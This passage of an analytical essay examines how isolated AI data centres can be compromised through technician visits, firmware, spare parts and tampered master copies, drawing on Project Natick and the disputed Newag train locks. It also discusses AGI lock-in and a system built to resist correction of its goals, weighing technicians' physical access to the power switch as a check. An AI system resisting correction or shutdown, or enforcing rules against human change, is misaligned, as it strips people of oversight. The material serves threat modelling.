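| Share of time compromised, no rebuilds | 9% | 37% |
| Share of time compromised, quarterly rebuilds | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| The same, if one compromise in ten survives rebuilds | 1.2% | 5% |

Rebuilding shortens compromises but does not prevent them, so the first row stays the same. A thief needs only one of these short periods to copy the model weights, and a saboteur might need only one too. Malware that waits 13 days before acting, as Stuxnet's speed attack did, would have enough time before the next rebuild in 86 percent of cases if it arrived on a random day of the quarter.

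The last row of the table matters most over decades, because compromises that survive a rebuild accumulate. There are several ways to survive one:

- Firmware in a drive, a network card or a power supply stays in place when staff erase the disks. Tampered firmware in the computer that does the reloading could also alter the clean copy on its way in, much as fast16 altered programs as they loaded.
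- Spare parts sit in a storeroom during the rebuild. If someone has tampered with one, the compromise returns on the day a technician fits it.
- A tampered master copy turns the rebuild into the means of attack, since it installs the compromise on every machine, including those no outsider has ever touched. Staff have to change the master copy whenever they accept an update, so they can't simply lock it away.

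The formula also assumes that visits are independent, which they rarely are. One contractor might make all 200 visits in a year with the same laptop, which either stays clean all year or infects the site every time. If the laptop is infected in one year out of 10,000, the average risk per visit is the same as before, but the chance of any compromise in fifty years falls from 63 percent to 0.5 percent. In that year, though, the laptop infects everything it connects to, including the backup system that should have taken over.

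Attackers also choose which visits to exploit. One visit with a 50 percent chance of success adds as much expected risk as 5,000 ordinary visits, or 25 years' worth. Attackers also try again, as Stuxnet's developers did when they infected the contractor Behpajooh with three successive versions. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing arrangements than for prediction. While the risk is small, halving the number of visits helps about as much as halving the risk of each visit.

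### Sealing the machines in

Microsoft's Project Natick eliminated technician visits by sealing servers in a container on the bottom of the North Sea. Microsoft raised the container on 9 July 2020 and reported that the servers had failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparison group on land. All About Industries' *Microsoft abandons the concept of reliable underwater data centers* gives failure rates of 0.7 percent under water and almost 6 percent on land, where 8 of 135 servers broke down.

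According to Microsoft, the researchers suspected two main causes. The container held nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and nobody was inside to bump into the equipment. If the researchers were right, technicians cause some of the faults they repair.

The factor of eight is uncertain because so few servers failed on land. Chance could easily have produced five or eleven failures there instead of eight, which would have made the factor about five or twelve. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center* also questions whether the two groups were comparable, since Microsoft might have given the underwater servers extra protection, different hardware or a lighter load. The article suggests that Microsoft may have dropped the idea because of its cost.

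At Meta's failure rate, the Venado supercomputer would have about 250 GPU faults a year. If sealing cut that by a factor of eight, as in the Natick result, about 156 of its 2,560 GPUs (six percent) would develop a fault in five years. An owner could install that many extra GPUs at the start and keep the door closed for those five years. This estimate is optimistic, because Natick did not test AI hardware, which runs hotter and usually needs liquid cooling.

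Microsoft's plan also had a five-year limit, after which it intended to raise each container and fit new hardware. On that schedule, the owner of a sealed site would have to trust about ten deliveries of equipment, and the people who install them, over fifty years. Each visit would replace all the hardware, and any compromise it introduced would be sealed in with the machines. If each visit had a one percent chance of introducing a compromise, the chance of at least one over fifty years would be almost ten percent.

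Natick was not air-gapped either. Its servers worked for Folding@home, which distributes computations for medical research over the internet, so engineers could presumably manage the software from land. At an isolated site, someone would have to bring each update to the container by hand, or the owner would have to do without.

### Spares, employees and robots

A stock of spare parts protects an owner against a vendor that goes out of business, raises its prices or refuses to sell. It also prevents attackers from tampering with later deliveries. But the stock would have to be large. If every GPU fault required a new part, a site like Venado would use about 12,500 GPUs in fifty years, nearly five times the number installed. Many faults disappear after a restart, so the real number would be lower, but some parts would also deteriorate in storage, since batteries lose capacity and seals harden.

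The owner still depends on whoever made the spares. Parts bought in bulk from one manufacturer may all share a hidden flaw, and the owner may discover it only after the warranty has expired, the product line has been discontinued and perhaps the manufacturer has closed. The firmware in old spares also keeps its security holes and ageing signatures.

Employing technicians directly keeps contractors' laptops off the site. It also lets the owner check people over a long period and notice changes in their behaviour. But employees can be recruited too, and a team of 30 whose members stay for eight years on average will include almost 190 people over fifty years. The technicians also need the manufacturer's diagnostic software, manuals and training, which have to come from outside whenever the equipment changes.

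Robots could replace some of this staff. Robot arms have moved cartridges in tape libraries for decades, which suits them because every cartridge has the same shape and every slot has a known position. Replacing a server can be almost as predictable if the manufacturer designs the rack and connectors for robots. Finding a coolant leak behind a cabinet or rebuilding a pump is much less predictable, and in 2026 data centres still rely on human technicians for most such work. Nobody has yet shown that robots can maintain a large AI site for decades, because such sites have existed for only a few years.

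A robot cannot be bribed and can record everything it does. However, it is a computer with physical access to every machine in the building, so an attacker who compromises it gains the access of both an engineering workstation and a technician. Its maker has to supply parts and software, and somebody has to repair it when it breaks. If all the robots run the same program, one tampered update compromises them all, which is the laptop problem on a larger scale.

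### Newag and the trains that would not start

An installation's own staff and stock of spare parts are of little use if the manufacturer's software will not run after a repair. A group of hackers says this happened to trains in Poland, though the manufacturer, Newag, denies it.

In 2017 Newag delivered eleven of its Impuls trains to Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional railway. In 2021 the railway invited bids for a major overhaul. Newag bid, but SPS, an independent repair company, won the contract. By April 2022, seven months into the contract, SPS could not get the trains to start. It hired members of Dragon Sector, a Polish hacking group, to find out why.

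iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks* describes what they reported. The trains' software counted the days a train stood unused and disabled it after ten. Two other trains, which were waiting for space at SPS and had never been there, stopped working in the same way. Newag got these two running again without explaining how. When the hackers examined them afterwards, the limit had risen to 21 days.

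They also found code that compared a train's GPS position with the locations of known workshops. One batch of trains switched off while passing through the station at Mińsk Mazowiecki, the town the other rival bidder is named after, and left passengers stranded.

In *We've not been trained for this*, a December 2024 talk by the hackers, q3k said that train operators had told a parliamentary group they paid Newag more than 20,000 euros to unlock a single train, which took the company ten minutes.

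Newag rejects the accusation completely in its 2025 white paper, *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Is the Polish railway safe?"). The company says it never built in anything to cause faults or to stop competitors from servicing its trains. It argues that it had no motive, because maintenance makes up only about five percent of its business and unreliable trains would lose it orders. It also says that the railway had never bought a licence for the control software, and that SPS took on the work without the necessary software or skills. Newag adds that the hackers' interference, which it calls illegal, could have caused various faults. According to iFixit, Newag has also claimed that hackers added the locking code.

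The hackers' account fits the reported events better. The trains stopped before SPS hired the hackers, and poor workmanship at SPS cannot explain the failure of two trains that never reached its workshop. The point about motive is also weaker than it looks, because faults harm a manufacturer's reputation only if customers blame the manufacturer, and Newag blamed the workshop. But SPS was paying the hackers, who supplied much of the evidence about those two trains.

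In Warsaw, Newag is suing SPS and the hackers for 6,453,000 złoty over copyright and unfair competition. In Gdańsk, it is demanding another 5,100,000 złoty for unfair competition and infringement of personal rights. The Warsaw case began in July 2024 (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024, *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*). Both suits were still open when iFixit wrote, so no court had yet decided which side was right about the code.

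According to q3k, there were six official investigations into the Newag affair by December 2024, two of them criminal. The Central Anti-Corruption Bureau's *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units* states that its officers have been checking since March 2024 whether Newag applied certain technical solutions to 17 trains that the West Pomeranian region ordered in 2016. Newag says that Poland's competition authority declined in 2022 to open a case against it and treated the matter as a private dispute.

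If the hackers are right, an air gap would not protect against such a lock, because the code needed no connection to Newag, only a calendar and a GPS receiver. Another railway, Koleje Mazowieckie, got round the GPS check by unplugging the receiver, but it first had to know what the software was checking. The maker of a chiller or a server could also program it to stop after a long idle period or when an unfamiliar part is installed. The owner would see what looked like an ordinary fault that only the maker could repair.

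Newag's proposals would give a vendor considerable control even without such code. It wants any train with altered software taken out of service until the holder of the software licence has checked it, and 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked* reports that it demanded this for the trains the hackers had repaired. The demand is reasonable as a safety measure, since a mistake in a train's control software could hurt people. The check resembles the comparison with a trusted copy that would have exposed Stuxnet, but here the vendor holds the trusted copy and decides what counts as tampering.

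Newag stresses that a railway may use another workshop if it secures the documentation, the software and a licence that it can pass on, and the other side's account supports the same precaution. The owner of an isolated AI installation would have to obtain these before buying, while the vendor still wants the sale, and then test whether its own staff can restart the equipment without the vendor.

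### Could AI keep a set of rules in force for ever?

Whether relying on outsiders is a defect depends partly on what the installation is for. Most owners would just want reliable computing, but someone could also build AI systems to enforce a set of rules long after the people who made the rules are dead.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that this could become possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They call the result lock-in, meaning that many outcomes are possible before a certain time and far fewer afterwards. They think an institution run by AGI could pursue its original goals for millions of years, perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the power to defend itself. They do not claim that anyone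 will do this.

The argument starts with how an institution can preserve what its founders wanted. Written laws leave gaps because lawmakers cannot foresee every case. The institution could instead store a complete AI system that understands the founders' wishes, and start a fresh copy whenever a new question comes up.

Hardware faults need not corrupt such a system. If several copies of the data exist and each fails independently, the chance that a majority is wrong falls exponentially with the number of copies. With three copies that each have an error chance q, it is

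3q² − 2q³.

If q is one percent, that is about 0.03 percent. Computers can protect calculations the same way, by running each step on several machines and continuing with the most common result. To guard against earthquakes and other local disasters, the institution would keep copies in many places and replace any that are lost.

Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that the errors have to be independent, and that this is a fair assumption only for small hardware faults. As an exception, they give a meteor that hits a computer and destroys every bit at once. A more ordinary exception is a contractor who services all three sites. If every copy receives the same update from that contractor, the majority is as likely to be wrong as the contractor is to have been compromised, and adding copies does not help.

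They also propose resetting AI systems often to a state the institution has thoroughly tested, so that new experiences cannot gradually change the systems' goals. Like the quarterly rebuild, this depends on the master copy. If someone altered that copy unnoticed, every reset would preserve the alteration.

To assess the threat from people, the paper looks at why past regimes ended. Foreign armies destroyed some, such as Nazi Germany after twelve years. Others fell because soldiers or officials whose support they needed turned against them or stood aside. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and a regime whose essential work is done by loyal AI would not need human supporters. People could then harm it only by attacking it, not by refusing to work. To prevent attacks, the regime could assign an AI to watch each person constantly. The main doubt left in the paper is about cybersecurity,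 because a highly centralised world might be open to an attack that does damage everywhere at once.

The argument is strong on storage but weaker on physical work. It assumes that AI can do all of that work, including producing energy and materials, but in 2026 people still make an installation's chips and repair its pumps. The argument about interference also assumes an institution that no rival can challenge, whereas a single installation in one country would face foreign intelligence services, as Natanz did.

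### Is service access a weakness or a check?

People who want such a system to last have good reasons to regard every technician's visit as a danger. The system might protect rules worth keeping, such as the basic human rights and the ban on civilisation-destroying weapons that Finnveden and colleagues mention. They suggest that a good institution might be stable against everything except changes a society makes openly, by a vote or another agreed procedure. A contractor with a USB drive bypasses that procedure, so an employer nobody elected can change the rules without debate and possibly without anyone learning of it. Intelligence services and rich criminals are best able to exploit this access, so leaving it open does little for ordinary citizens. In a system designed to resist change, one successful intrusion might also be permanent.

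For people who fear permanent rule, the same dependence on outsiders is one of the last protections. Every government so far has needed people to carry out its orders, and those people could refuse. If AI takes over the work of soldiers, police and officials, the technicians who keep the AI running may be among the few whose refusal still matters. They could refuse by staying at home, without sabotage or deception. The founders may also have made a mistake that becomes obvious only after decades, and a system built to resist changes to its goals might resist the correction too. If the system controls the official procedure for changing the rules, that procedure is of little use, and someone needs physical access to the power switch.

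Each argument is sound, but only for one use of the technicians' access. Refusing to work is public and reversible and needs many people to cooperate, whereas secret tampering needs only one or two people and may never be discovered. Safeguards such as two-person work, independent logs and comparison with trusted copies make tampering harder without making the technicians less necessary. An owner can therefore protect the model's weights while preserving the technicians' ability to refuse.

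This separation has limits, because a cooling engineer who can shut down a tyrant's computers can also shut down a hospital's, or threaten to do so for money. If the hackers' account is right, Newag used its power over other people's machines to collect unlock fees. A group that seizes the site could use the same access to take over the system, then dismiss the technicians who might have stopped it. The same access allows a justified refusal, blackmail or a coup, and the people involved will disagree about which is happening. Stuxnet's makers presumably saw it as a check on a dangerous nuclear programme, while Iran saw it as sabotage.

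If technicians refused to make repairs, the effect may also be slow. At Meta's failure rate, a machine like Venado would take about seven years to lose half its GPUs without repairs, even if restarts fixed none of the faults. Technicians who run the power supply or the cooling could stop the machine much sooner. Spares, robots and sealed containers would extend the time a site can run without technicians. An owner might buy such equipment to keep out saboteurs or to outlast a strike, and an observer could not tell which from the purchases alone.
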